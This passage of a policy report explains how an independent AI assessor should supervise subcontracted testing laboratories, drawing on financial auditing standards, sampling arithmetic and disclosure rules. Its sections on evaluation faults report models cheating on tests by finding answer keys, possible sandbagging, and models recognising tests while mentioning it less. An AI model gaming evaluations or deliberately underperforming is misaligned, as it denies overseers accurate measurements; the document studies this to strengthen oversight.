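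The IVO has to negotiate the matching terms with the developer before it signs the subcontract. It can't safely let the laboratory keep records, approach officials or disclose a disagreement if it has already promised the developer that its subcontractors won't.

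## Supervising the subcontractor and checking its results

Once the laboratory starts work, the IVO must check whether it can rely on the results. Section 5(d) of the July U.S. House of Representatives bill makes the IVO responsible for subcontracted work but doesn't specify how to supervise it. Financial auditors already have rules for this, because a company with subsidiaries in many countries often needs several audit firms, and some estimates, such as the size of an oil reserve, require expertise that few accountants have.

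### Three auditing standards

*AS 1201* gives the most detailed steps. It is a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. Its current rules on using other firms apply to fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024, according to PCAOB guidance. The lead auditor has to tell the other firm in writing what to test and which risks to look for, review the firm's written plan, and send back any changes in writing. Afterwards, the firm states in writing whether it followed the instructions and explains any departures. Before releasing its report, the lead auditor reviews the firm's documents and decides whether it needs more evidence.

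The steps in AS 1201 apply to other accounting firms. A biology laboratory more closely resembles an outside specialist from another field, and those specialists come under a separate standard, AS 1210. The AS 1201 steps still suit an AI assessment because the laboratory performs a whole portion of the work rather than only advising on one figure.

*International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (ISA 600), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) in 2022, covers audits of corporate groups. It requires a group auditor to check that each subsidiary's auditor has the skill and time for the work, to set error limits for that work, and to evaluate the design of the tests where the risk is high. If the group auditor has serious concerns about a subsidiary's auditor, it must get the evidence without involving that auditor.

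ISA 620 covers experts in fields other than accounting. New Zealand's version, the XRB's *Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert* (2011), requires the auditor to understand the field well enough to define the expert's task and judge the result. The auditor must then evaluate the expert's findings, important assumptions, methods and data. For audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, amendments from the IAASB (2026) also prohibit an auditor from using an expert if it concludes that the expert lacks the necessary competence or has a conflict that safeguards can't sufficiently reduce. The amendments also change ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on matters other than past financial information and is the standard an accounting firm would probably use for an AI assessment.

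| Standard | Whose work it covers | What an IVO can borrow | Where it fails for AI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS 1201 | Another accounting firm | Written instructions, an agreed plan and a signed statement of any departures | It assumes that both firms follow the same professional standards, and AI testers have no equivalent |
| ISA 600 (Revised) | The auditor of one part of a group | Limits set in advance and closer checks where the risk is highest | It adds up errors in money, but different dangers have no common unit |
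| ISA 620 | An expert in another field | A review of the expert's assumptions, methods and data | It treats general acceptance in the field as a sign of a good method, but many AI test methods are too new to have it |

ISA 620 describes the relationship best, since the IVO hires the laboratory for knowledge the IVO lacks, but AS 1201 gives the better procedure. An IVO could follow the steps in AS 1201 and judge the work by ISA 620's criteria. Under ISA 620, an outside expert's working papers belong to the expert and aren't part of the audit records unless the parties agree otherwise. The IVO should reverse this default, so the subcontract has to give it access to the papers.

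### Agreeing the plan and the thresholds

The test plan should specify the model version, whether its safeguards are on, the tools it can use, the number of attempts and the scoring method. It should also include a pilot, a small trial that can expose problems before they affect the main results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, has useful questions about pilots, such as whether the scorer was reliable and whether any scores were close to the maximum. If a model scores 97 percent in the pilot, the main test will reveal little about how much more it can do.

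The IVO should set the thresholds before anyone sees the results. Under ISA 600, the group auditor sets a lower error limit for each subsidiary than for the whole group, because small undetected errors can add up. If an error of $10 million would matter to the group, the limit for one subsidiary might be $6 million. The group auditor also sets a much lower amount above which the firm auditing the subsidiary must report any error it finds.

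An AI assessment needs a similar pair of thresholds. Suppose volunteers without the model get 30 percent of the steps in a biological planning task right. The IVO and the laboratory might agree that 50 percent with the model would count as substantial help, and that the laboratory must report anything above 35 percent. Unlike the group auditor, the IVO can't add these percentages to the results of the cyber tests, so it should set the reporting threshold low and have its own staff read both subcontractors' findings together.

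The plan also needs a rule, set before testing, for how to treat runs in which the model cheats, for instance by finding the answer key. A laboratory that chose the rule after seeing the results could influence how capable the model appears. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of the values reliable.

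Agreeing on a rule in advance would have stopped anyone from choosing the convenient figure, though it wouldn't have made the estimate reliable. If the laboratory later finds a good reason to change the rule, it should report the results under both versions.

### Watching sessions and reading raw records

ISA 620 lists observation among the ways to check an expert's work. For tests with human volunteers, someone from the IVO should attend the pilot, at least one ordinary session chosen at short notice, and a scoring session. The observer doesn't have to be a biologist to notice that testers are giving hints or stopping early, or that two scorers keep disagreeing. Testers may take more care when a client is in the room, so the IVO should compare the sessions it attended with those it didn't.

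Software runs many AI tests overnight, so there is no session for the IVO to attend. The IVO can instead watch the laboratory set up the software, and then read the transcripts. It should start with a count of every run, including those the laboratory stopped or discarded. If the laboratory started 430 runs and scored only 400, it has to explain what happened to the other 30.

The transcripts should include the model's reasoning as well as its answers, if the developer can provide it. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. Without that text, a reviewer may have trouble telling a real solution from a copied one. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to have a capability when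 it has only exploited the test. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* also describes very long tasks on which the agent appeared to succeed but had cheated. Reviewers should therefore examine the most impressive successes as well as the failures.

The signing partner can't leave all this reading to others. The PCAOB lets the partner in charge of an audit use assistants, but the partner must review enough of the records to determine that the team made its important judgments properly and that the evidence supports the conclusions. In an AI assessment, the partner would similarly read the laboratory's main findings, its departures from the plan and any serious disagreement, while the IVO's biologist would read the transcripts.

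### Faults that complete records can hide

A laboratory can follow its plan exactly, keep every record and still get the wrong answer. Four faults are especially easy for a reviewer from another field to miss.

The laboratory may have put too little effort into elicitation, or drawing out the model's abilities. A model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better instructions, extra training or software tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework only half marks for elicitation. The framework listed suitable methods, but the developer hadn't shown that it would put in as much effort as a likely attacker.

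Test results also depend on how much computation the model is given. The flyingpenguin blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* reports that a June 2026 evaluation by the UK institute found that models solved harder tasks when they had more tokens (units of text) and more attempts. This suggests that the IVO can check the laboratory's results without expertise in biology by asking it to double the budget on some of the failed runs. If many of them now succeed, the original test hadn't reached the limit of the model's ability.

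The second fault is broken test software, which can be hard to find. In 2024, OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing the bad ones. It later had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4 percent of those 138. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. The rate for the full set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that the model struggled with, but those flawed problems alone make up about 16 percent of the set.

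OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement coding benchmark, then found that about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks were broken too. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Pass rates had risen to 80.3 percent, so if 30 percent of the tasks were broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks were both broken and passed. Some checks were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, a problem that a reviewer who looks only at failures would miss.

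In a test for dangerous abilities, a check that rejects correct answers makes the model look safer than it is. Question format can have a similar effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that question format and the software around a model affect measured safety. It predicts that multiple-choice questions will also misrepresent biological and cyber risks, but does not test this.

The third fault is that the model may have been trained on the test answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some SWE-bench Verified solutions or problem details. Gemini reproduced details word for word when given only a task's ID. In a biology test, memorized answers could make a model look more dangerous than it would on new problems. In a test of safeguards, a model that had learned to refuse the published questions could look safer than it is. The laboratory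 can check for both by adding unpublished questions and rewording some of the old ones.

The fourth fault arises when a model behaves differently because it detects the test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to deceive its overseers. A model with those abilities could deliberately do badly on the tests, which is called sandbagging. Low scores would then show only the minimum that the model can do. The argument would also be circular, because it relies on test results that can be trusted only if the model lacks those abilities.

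Laboratories can reduce models' awareness of being tested but can't yet rule it out. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared the UK institute's test software with the original version of Petri, a tool for testing model behavior. With the institute's version, models less often mentioned being tested. According to the study, though, the AI system running the tests may have chosen conversations in which it failed to notice this awareness.

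A model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognize the test. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI warned in its system card against taking the drop as good news. The newer model might recognize tests just as often but mention it less.

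Reading a sample of transcripts has the same weakness. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* describes a check in which another Claude model graded random transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, and a researcher reviewed the grader's responses on the suspicious ones. Anthropic found no explicit cases but said that subtle ones could easily go undetected.

Sometimes a subcontractor has to report that its test didn't work. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo Research couldn't produce meaningful results on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of the testing. An IVO should pay a subcontractor in full for such a finding, because otherwise the subcontractor has a reason to deliver a score it doesn't believe.

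### Repeating 60 of 400 runs

Repeating a sample can catch mistakes in individual runs, such as a wrong score or a tool that crashed. Suppose that the laboratory completed 400 runs, *k* of them are wrong, and the IVO repeats 60 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong run is:

P = 1 − C(400 − *k*, 60) ÷ C(400, 60)

Here C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all 60 runs in the sample are correct. With four wrong runs, the calculation simplifies, because all four have to be among the 340 runs that the IVO didn't choose:

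P = 1 − (340 × 339 × 338 × 337) ÷ (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.48

A reviewer can miss a wrong run in the sample, so the last column below assumes that the reviewer recognizes four out of five of the wrong runs there.

| Wrong runs among 400 | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance that the reviewer notices at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 93% |
| 4 | 48% | 40% |
| 1 | 15% | 12% |

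A sample of 60 is therefore likely to reveal widespread carelessness but can easily miss a rare mistake. Even if the reviewer catches every error in the sample and finds none, the IVO can conclude only, with about 95 percent confidence, that no more than 18 of the 400 runs are wrong. If four runs were wrong, the IVO would need to repeat 211 runs to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

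A rare mistake can matter more in AI testing than in bookkeeping. If three of the four wrong runs are successful attacks that the laboratory scored as failures, they could change the conclusion about the model. The IVO should therefore also check runs it chooses deliberately, such as the longest ones and those close to a threshold. It should report them separately, since the formula applies only to the random sample.

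The IVO can repeat a test by rescoring the saved transcript, which checks the scoring, or by running the model again. A new run may end differently even if nobody made a mistake, because a model's output is usually partly random. If a model solves a task half the time, a single rerun will disagree with the original result half the time. An IVO that reruns the model should therefore run each selected task several times and compare success rates.

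Neither method will find a fault in the set-up if the IVO repeats the runs with the same fault. If a configuration error blocks the model's search tool in all 400 runs, for example, all 60 repeats will fail in the same way and match the laboratory's results. The IVO might wrongly take this perfect agreement as strong evidence. The same would happen with a token budget that is too small, a faulty answer key or a model that recognizes the test.

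The IVO has to change something about the test to find such faults. It could write its own version of the scoring software, have a different specialist set up ten of the runs, or give the model a task it is known to be able to do. If the model fails that task as well, the problem is probably in the software. These checks cost more per run than repetition, but they would be worth giving up some of the 60 repeats.

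### When the IVO and the laboratory disagree

Under AS 1201, everyone on an audit team has to raise disagreements about significant issues. If a specialist's work doesn't provide enough evidence, the auditor must do more work or ask the specialist to do it. ISA 620 similarly allows the auditor to ask the expert for further work, carry out extra procedures or use another expert. If none of this settles the matter, the auditor may have to qualify its opinion.

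The best way to settle a dispute over an AI test depends on its cause. If the IVO and the laboratory disagree about what happened in a run, they can read the transcript together. If they disagree about the method, the laboratory can run part of the test both ways. A dispute about what a result means is harder to settle. For example, two biologists may agree that a model corrected an error in a volunteer's plan but disagree about whether the volunteer would have found the same correction in a textbook.

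An independent biologist could give an opinion on that, ideally without knowing which side holds which view. The IVO shouldn't compromise between the two judgments, because the result may be a level of danger that neither expert believes in. It also shouldn't ask the laboratory to change its finding. The IVO should keep the original finding in the records with its reasons for disagreeing, and the report should describe any dispute that limits what the IVO can conclude.

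The IVO needs to leave time to check the laboratory's results before the six-month reporting deadline. If the laboratory delivers everything in the last week, the IVO can't order new tests. The plan could require the laboratory to share results after the first 100 runs, when the tests are still easy to change.

### Evidence from audits that several firms share

Shared audits are common in financial auditing. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB OKs Changes in the Oversight of Audits Involving Outside Auditors* reports that 26 percent of US public company audits in 2021 used more than one auditor. Of those, 66 percent involved at least two auditors besides the lead firm, and 28 percent (about 7 percent of all public company audits) involved five or more.

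The PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of New Requirements for the Lead Auditor's Use* cites deficiencies that inspectors have kept finding in coordination and communication between lead firms and other auditors, such as misunderstandings about how much work the other auditor needs to do. The PCAOB warns that poor supervision can make the whole audit deficient.

These findings are good evidence that such failures occur, but they don't show how much sharing an audit contributes to them. The statement gives no failure rate, and the 2021 figures count shared audits without measuring their quality. Companies that need several auditors also tend to be larger and more complex, so their audits might have more problems even if one firm did all the work. To measure the effect, a study would have to compare shared and single-firm audits of similar companies.

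The findings do support giving a subcontractor detailed written instructions, since much of the trouble comes from firms misunderstanding each other. Misunderstandings are probably more likely between an IVO and a biology laboratory than between two accounting firms, which share the same training and vocabulary. For example, "significant" may mean "important" to the auditor and "unlikely to be due to chance" to the scientist.

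### Can an auditor supervise work it couldn't do itself?

ISA 620 assumes that auditors can evaluate an expert's work even if they couldn't do it themselves. An accountant who couldn't estimate an oil reserve can still check where the data came from, whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the result fits the other evidence. Auditors may learn about the field from courses, from colleagues or from the expert whose work they are reviewing. Learning from that expert is risky in AI testing, because a laboratory with a poor method will probably teach the auditor to accept it.

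ISA 600 offers little help with this problem. It lets a group auditor make up for another firm's weaknesses by becoming more involved or doing some of the work itself, but an IVO can't do that if only the laboratory has the necessary skill. Even the three experts who reviewed each problem in OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified missed many flaws, and a generalist would probably have missed more.

An IVO could hire a second expert to review the subcontractor's work. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, outside reviewers examined the argument closely and concluded that the tests for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, covered much less than their number suggested. They also pointed out that the tests measured whether the model took certain actions, which isn't the same as awareness. A review like this would cost a small fraction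 as much as the original tests. But there are few specialists, and the second expert may have learned the same methods from the same people as the first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

An in-house reviewer is available throughout the assessment and learns how the specialist's work fits with the rest of it. An outside expert who sees only the final report can't ask for a better pilot. But a single employee may fall behind the field or lack the standing to challenge a famous laboratory. AI tools could help such a reviewer examine the records. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents working with a human researcher found 200 broken tasks, while teams of five engineers found 249 and were much more likely to notice checks that were too weak. An IVO could use agents to select suspicious transcripts, but it shouldn't treat the remaining ones as cleared, or use the developer's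 own model without verifying its selections another way.

If the laboratory publishes its methods, people outside the assessment can look for mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit procedures be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but also that auditors protect their criteria against gaming. These aims conflict if publishing a method means publishing the test questions, which could then end up in training data. The laboratory can publish its test design, scoring rules and a few retired questions, and keep the questions still in use secret. For biological weapons, even that may reveal too much, and the IVO would have to rely on reviewers with access to the confidential material.

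The IVO should already have an in-house reviewer for each subcontracted field, who can judge when to bring in a second expert or ask the laboratory to publish its method. A second expert is worth paying for when a subcontractor's finding could change the overall conclusion, even if the finding is reassuring. If the IVO has no reviewer in the field and can't find an independent expert, it can check whether the laboratory followed the plan but not whether the plan was sound. It should then report that part of the assessment as a limitation, even if it has repeated all 400 runs.

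## Signing the assessment report

Once the IVO has checked the laboratory's results and reached its overall conclusion, one person has to sign for the whole report. Section 5(f)(2)(F) of the July U.S. House of Representatives bill gives this job to the IVO's "lead assessment partner or equivalent responsible official" (the signing partner), and nobody at the subcontractor has to sign.

The IVO must send the signed report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't receive a critical report first and press for changes before officials see it. But mistakes reach officials too. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting the companies influence the conclusions. An IVO could do that before signing by sending the developer a description of each test, such as the model version and the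 tools it had, without the results. The laboratory, by contrast, needs to read every passage about its work, including the conclusions the IVO draws from it.

### The four certifications

The signing partner certifies four things, and for each one needs something in writing from every subcontractor:

| What the partner certifies | What the partner should have from each subcontractor |
|---|---|
| "the report is accurate and does not omit any material information" | Its signed findings, a list of discarded runs and failed tests, and confirmation that the final text describes its work correctly |
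| "the IVO was qualified to conduct the assessment" | The names and records of the people who actually did the work, to compare with the licence plan |
| "the IVO is free from conflicts of interest", as the regulations define them | A declaration for the organization and each team member, dated no earlier than the day before signing |
| The assessment complied with the licensing regulations under section 3(c) | A statement of how it met each regulation that applied to its work, with any exceptions |

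The accuracy certification covers the subcontractor's work because it applies to the whole report. It is also stricter than what a financial auditor signs. Under PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the US standard for audit reports that raise no objection to the accounts, the auditor gives an opinion based on "reasonable assurance". The signing partner under the July bill certifies that the report is accurate, without a qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge". Section 5(o) prohibits only knowing misrepresentations and omissions, so an unnoticed scoring fault could make the certification false without the IVO violating that section.

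Precise wording reduces that risk. "The laboratory scored 12 of 400 runs as successful" stays true even if someone later finds a fault in the scoring, but "the model succeeded in 12 of 400 runs" may not. An IVO can't write the whole report this way because it has to judge whether the developer's mitigation is adequate.

The rules for group audits suggest what a laboratory's closing letter should contain. IAASB's *ISA 600 (Revised)* requires the group auditor to ask each subsidiary's auditor whether it did the requested work, followed the independence rules, and saw signs of bias in management's figures. The subsidiary's auditor must also report its overall findings and any significant matter it has raised with the subsidiary's managers. In its letter, the laboratory could report any attempt by the developer's staff to change a test and anything important it told them directly. If the laboratory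 finishes two months before the signing date, it should confirm at signing that it has since found no problem with its results.

The certification on qualifications mentions only the IVO, but it seems to cover the subcontractor's qualifications indirectly. If the IVO relied on the laboratory for its knowledge of biology, it is hard to see how the IVO was qualified to conduct the assessment unless the laboratory was competent. The licence does not settle whether the subcontractor was qualified, because the Under Secretary reviewed the subcontractors in the plan, and different people may have done the work. ISA 600 is clearer because it expressly requires the partner in charge to check other auditors' skill and time.

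The certification on conflicts has a more serious gap. If the laboratory gets half its revenue from the developer, the partner could still truthfully certify that the IVO has no conflict, unless the regulations define an IVO's conflicts to include those of its subcontractors. On the broad reading of section 5(d)(2), the laboratory "stands in the place of" the IVO and its conflict counts as the IVO's, but a partner shouldn't rely on either reading. The partner also certifies that the IVO "was" qualified, meaning during the assessment, but that it "is" free from conflicts, meaning on the day of signing, so a conflict that arises in the last week counts.

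The certification on compliance may close both gaps, because it is about the assessment and not the IVO. Section 5(d)(2) applies the rules on qualifications and conflicts to the laboratory's portion, so if the laboratory broke those rules, the assessment arguably didn't comply with the regulations. The opposing argument is that conflict rules apply to organizations, and that an assessment complies if it meets the minimum requirements in section 3(c)(3). A cautious partner would sign only if the certification is true on both readings. But the certification covers only compliance with the regulations, so a laboratory that destroyed records in breach of section 5(l) would not make it false unless the regulations repeated that duty.

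The simplest remedy is for the partner to add a sentence certifying that each subcontractor was qualified for its portion and free from conflicts. If the partner can't truthfully add it, the IVO needs to fix or disclose the problem. Under ISA 600, a group auditor would have to get the evidence without the conflicted firm. But an IVO that discovers a conflict a week before its deadline can't repeat months of biology tests, so it should disclose the conflict, report the biology as a limitation, and not use the laboratory's findings to reassure anyone.

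### Sole or divided responsibility

A lead auditor that uses another firm's work can take full responsibility for that work or divide responsibility with the other firm. If they divide it, the report identifies which firm audited which part, and each firm is responsible for its own part.

PCAOB's *AS 1206* allows a US lead auditor to divide responsibility for an audit with another firm under several conditions. The lead auditor must tell the other firm in writing that it plans to divide responsibility. The other firm must confirm in writing that it is independent and licensed, and that it performed its audit and issued its own report under PCAOB standards. The lead auditor must determine that the other firm knows the relevant rules. The other firm must also be registered with the PCAOB if it played a substantial role or if the business it audited is itself a public company, broker or dealer.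 If these conditions aren't met, the lead auditor must do the work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw.

When a lead auditor divides responsibility for an audit with another firm, the lead auditor's report must name that firm and give the size of its part, for instance as a percentage of the company's assets and revenue. The sample wording in AS 1206, the standard for these audits, states that the lead auditor's opinion on that part is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". AS 1206 applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2024). CPA Practice Advisor's *Audit Standards* (2022) explains that divided responsibility is uncommon and that the lead auditor doesn't supervise the other firm's work.

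Under ISA 600, by contrast, the group auditor's report must not refer to another auditor unless law or regulation requires it. If a reference is required, the report must state that the reference does not reduce the responsibility of the partner in charge or that partner's firm. The UK version also gives the partner in charge overall responsibility for the group audit, including other auditors' work, according to *Group auditing* by ICAEW, the British accountancy institute.

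US rules also allow an auditor to name other firms while keeping full responsibility. Under AS 3101, an auditor that does so in its report must state that it is responsible for their work and has either supervised it or performed procedures to assume responsibility for it. It must name each firm that contributed at least 5 percent of the audit hours and give that firm's share. It reports smaller contributors as a group.

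The July bill leaves sole responsibility with the IVO, because section 5(d)(3) keeps the IVO responsible for the report and its certifications "notwithstanding any subcontracting". The bill has no exception like the one in AS 1206. It requires only one signature, from an official of the IVO.

Naming the laboratory in the report therefore does not change who is responsible. Even an express disclaimer would fail, because an IVO can't use its own report to escape a statutory duty. The disclaimer could also make matters worse for the signing partner, who would be certifying the report as accurate even though it misstated the law by making the laboratory alone responsible for the biology findings.

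The bill's drafters had good reason not to copy AS 1206. A subsidiary has its own accounts, so another firm can audit them in full and give an opinion on them. Readers can also see how much of the group's assets the subsidiary holds, say, 20 percent. An IVO can't separate out a biology laboratory's findings in the same way, because they are only one input to the overall judgment on mitigation. Biological risk also isn't a fixed percentage of the total risk. Finally, the conditions in AS 1206 depend on shared professional standards, which AI testers don't have.

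None of this binds the auditors that developers are hiring under the White House accord. Their contracts should specify who signs the report and who is responsible for subcontracted work, and they could copy the four certifications.

### What the report should disclose

The report must describe the IVO's methods and any limits on its work, but section 5(f) does not expressly require it to identify the subcontractors or the people who did the tests. That is odd, because section 4(c) requires the report of a compliance audit, the narrower review, to list the personnel involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would know from the licence plan which subcontractors an IVO proposed to use, but not which of them worked on a particular assessment. Regulations under section 3(c) could require that information. Until they do, an IVO should include it anyway.

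For each subcontractor, the report should give:

- its legal name and the questions it answered
- the model version, the test dates and the main methods
- its share of the staff hours
- any access it asked for and didn't get
- whether it agrees with the report's account of its work

The subcontractor's legal name can be hard to get right. US audit firms have to report participating firms to the PCAOB on Form AP. *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors*, a statement by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes forms that omitted information or failed to report the correct legal entity. A laboratory may belong to a university, a charity and a spin-off company at once, each with different funders. Readers can't check for conflicts of interest unless they know which of them signed the subcontract.

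The 5 percent threshold in AS 3101 would cover both subcontractors in the invented $6 million assessment. The biology subcontractor received 15 percent of the fee and the cyber subcontractor 20 percent, and their shares of the hours would probably be similar. But hours are a poor guide to importance in AI testing, because a specialist could spend three days reading transcripts and find the one attack that changes the conclusion. An IVO should therefore name any subcontractor whose findings could have changed the overall conclusion, however few hours it worked.

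Section 5(e)(3) requires the report to describe material limits on the access or information "available to the IVO". The developer may have given the IVO everything it asked for but restricted the laboratory. Suppose the test plan allowed 14 days with a version of the model that had no safeguards, but the laboratory got three. The shorter period weakens the assessment no matter whose access the developer cut, so the report should give both figures rather than say only that the laboratory had limited access.

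The bill doesn't mention dissent. ISA 600 requires a group auditor to record in its files how it responded to another auditor's important findings, but doesn't require it to publish any disagreement. An IVO needs a stricter practice because of the accuracy certification. A disagreement is material if accepting the subcontractor's view would change a finding, a recommendation or the overall conclusion.

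For example, suppose the IVO and the laboratory agreed before testing that a score of 50 percent on a biological planning task would count as substantial help. Volunteers using the model score 54 percent. The IVO discounts the result because testers gave hints in two sessions. The laboratory removes those sessions, gets 52 percent and stands by its finding. If the IVO reports only that the tests "did not establish substantial help", it leaves out material information. It should give the threshold, both scores and the laboratory's own wording of its finding, then explain why it disagrees. Minor disagreements can stay in the files so that they don't distract readers from the important ones.

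The developer prepares the public version of the report, so it may try to remove a laboratory's name or dissent. Privacy is one of the grounds for redaction in section 5(m) and could justify removing the names of individual scientists, but an organization's name is rarely a secret. The developer could redact a trade secret within a dissent, but it can't remove the dissent just to avoid embarrassment. The IVO can put sensitive test details in a confidential annex.

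### Naming subcontractors

The main reason to name subcontractors is that readers can't otherwise judge their expertise, look for conflicts of interest that the IVO missed, or see when several IVOs relied on the same laboratory. A laboratory may also be more careful if it expects to be named, and a good one will gain a public record that helps it win work.

The main objection is that readers will take the name as a disclaimer. Under PCAOB's AS 1205, which AS 1206 replaced, a reference to another auditor in the report indicated that the two firms had divided responsibility. A lawyer or investor who learned to read audit reports under that rule could easily conclude that an IVO that names a laboratory isn't responsible for the laboratory's work.

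A well-known name can also make readers trust the report too much. If METR tested one risk, some will assume that it endorsed the whole assessment. Some laboratories may refuse to be named because they fear harassment, or because other AI developers might stop hiring them after a critical finding.

US auditors partly avoid the problem with a separate form. Rule 3211, printed in the Federal Register, requires a firm to file Form AP for each audit report it issues for a public company. The form names the partner in charge and participating firms, so investors can look them up even if the audit report omits them. Another firm counts as a participant only if the signing firm assumes responsibility for its work, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Form AP, Auditor Reporting of Certain Audit Participants* (2016). The Under Secretary could create a similar public register for IVOs, but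 the July bill doesn't require one.

An IVO can name the subcontractor in the report and accept responsibility for its work in the same sentence. This addresses the concern that naming the subcontractor will look like a disclaimer of responsibility. It is also better than omitting the name, because a reader who later learns about an unnamed laboratory may suspect that the IVO was hiding it. The report should also state which risks the laboratory did not test, so that readers don't trust the rest of the assessment because of the laboratory's reputation. If a laboratory has a serious safety reason to remain anonymous, the IVO can name it only in the unredacted report and describe its qualifications in the public one.

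### Do signatures and names improve audits?

Brundage and colleagues support signed findings partly because signatures have improved financial audits. The research on that is mixed.

Britain began requiring the partner in charge to sign the audit report by name for financial years starting in April 2008 or later. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), Carcello and Li compared British companies before and after the change. Accounting adjustments that a company's circumstances didn't explain were smaller afterwards, which researchers use as a rough sign of better auditing. Companies were also less likely to meet an earnings threshold, auditors qualified their opinions more often, and audit fees rose. The requirement took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

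Studies of other countries don't confirm the benefit. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm, Schelleman and colleagues, 2014) found no evidence that a similar requirement in the Netherlands improved audits. US rules put the partner's name on Form AP but don't require a personal signature. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues, 2019) compared affected companies with several control groups and found no consistent change in audit quality soon after the US rule took effect. Signing a report might affect a partner more than being named on a form, which could explain the difference between Britain and the United States, but not the Dutch result.

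Naming other participants has a clearer effect on readers. *Who Did the Audit?* (Dee, Lulseged and Zhang, 2015) studied companies whose use of other auditors first became public through PCAOB filings. The companies' share prices fell on average, and investors then reacted less to their earnings announcements. A matched group of companies without such disclosures showed neither effect. Investors evidently cared who had done the work, but the study can't show whether they feared divided responsibility or expected a worse audit. Matching also may not account for all the ways that companies needing several auditors differ from others.

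These studies give only weak support for the signature in the July bill, because they measure audit quality through accounting figures and none tests whether a signer notices a specialist's mistake. Researchers would have only about ten IVO reports a year to study, two for each of about five very large developers. The signature is still worth requiring because it adds little burden and gives one person a strong reason to ask the laboratory difficult questions, but the auditor also needs an in-house biologist who understands the answers.

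### Two sample sentences

This sentence names an invented laboratory and keeps the IVO's responsibility whole:

> Northfield Laboratory carried out the biological tests in chapter 4. We supervised and evaluated its work, and we are responsible for every finding in this report, including those based on its tests.

This one wrongly disclaims responsibility:

> Northfield Laboratory carried out the biological tests in chapter 4. The part of our conclusion on biological risk that relates to those tests is based solely on Northfield's findings.

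The wrong sentence closely follows the sample wording in AS 1206, so an accountant might copy it in good faith. It would be proper in a US financial audit with divided responsibility, but under the July bill it suggests a division that section 5(d)(3) doesn't allow. Softer phrases, such as "we express no view on the laboratory's methods", can have the same effect. AS 3101 has a useful rule for its section on the hardest judgments in an audit. It bans language that readers could view as "disclaiming, qualifying, restricting, or minimizing" the auditor's responsibility.

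An IVO still has to disclose what it couldn't check. "We could not examine the transcripts of 40 of the 400 runs" is a limitation, because it describes a gap in the evidence without shifting responsibility for it to someone else. The report's conclusion has to reflect that limitation. If the missing transcripts include the model's most successful runs, the IVO can't disclose the gap in chapter 4 and then call the biological risk low in the summary.

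## Acting on urgent findings and keeping the assessment up to date

The July U.S. House bill gives an IVO 72 hours to tell the government about an imminent catastrophic risk and seven days to correct an earlier finding. Both deadlines start when the IVO "determines" something, and the bill doesn't cover cases where a subcontractor reaches the conclusion first. Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, so anyone drafting a contract should check these deadlines against the newer text.

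### Referral within 72 hours

If an IVO determines that a model falls short of acceptable risk mitigation "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", Section 5(p)(1)(B) requires it to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce "as soon as practicable", and at most 72 hours after the determination. An IVO that makes this determination on Friday afternoon and can reach the Secretary's office that evening shouldn't wait until Monday.

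The referral goes to the Secretary, not to the Under Secretary who licenses IVOs, because only the Secretary can issue an emergency order under section 8. An IVO that alerts only the Under Secretary, its usual contact, may therefore miss the deadline. The draft subcontract clause that lets a laboratory speak to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General should also name the Secretary.

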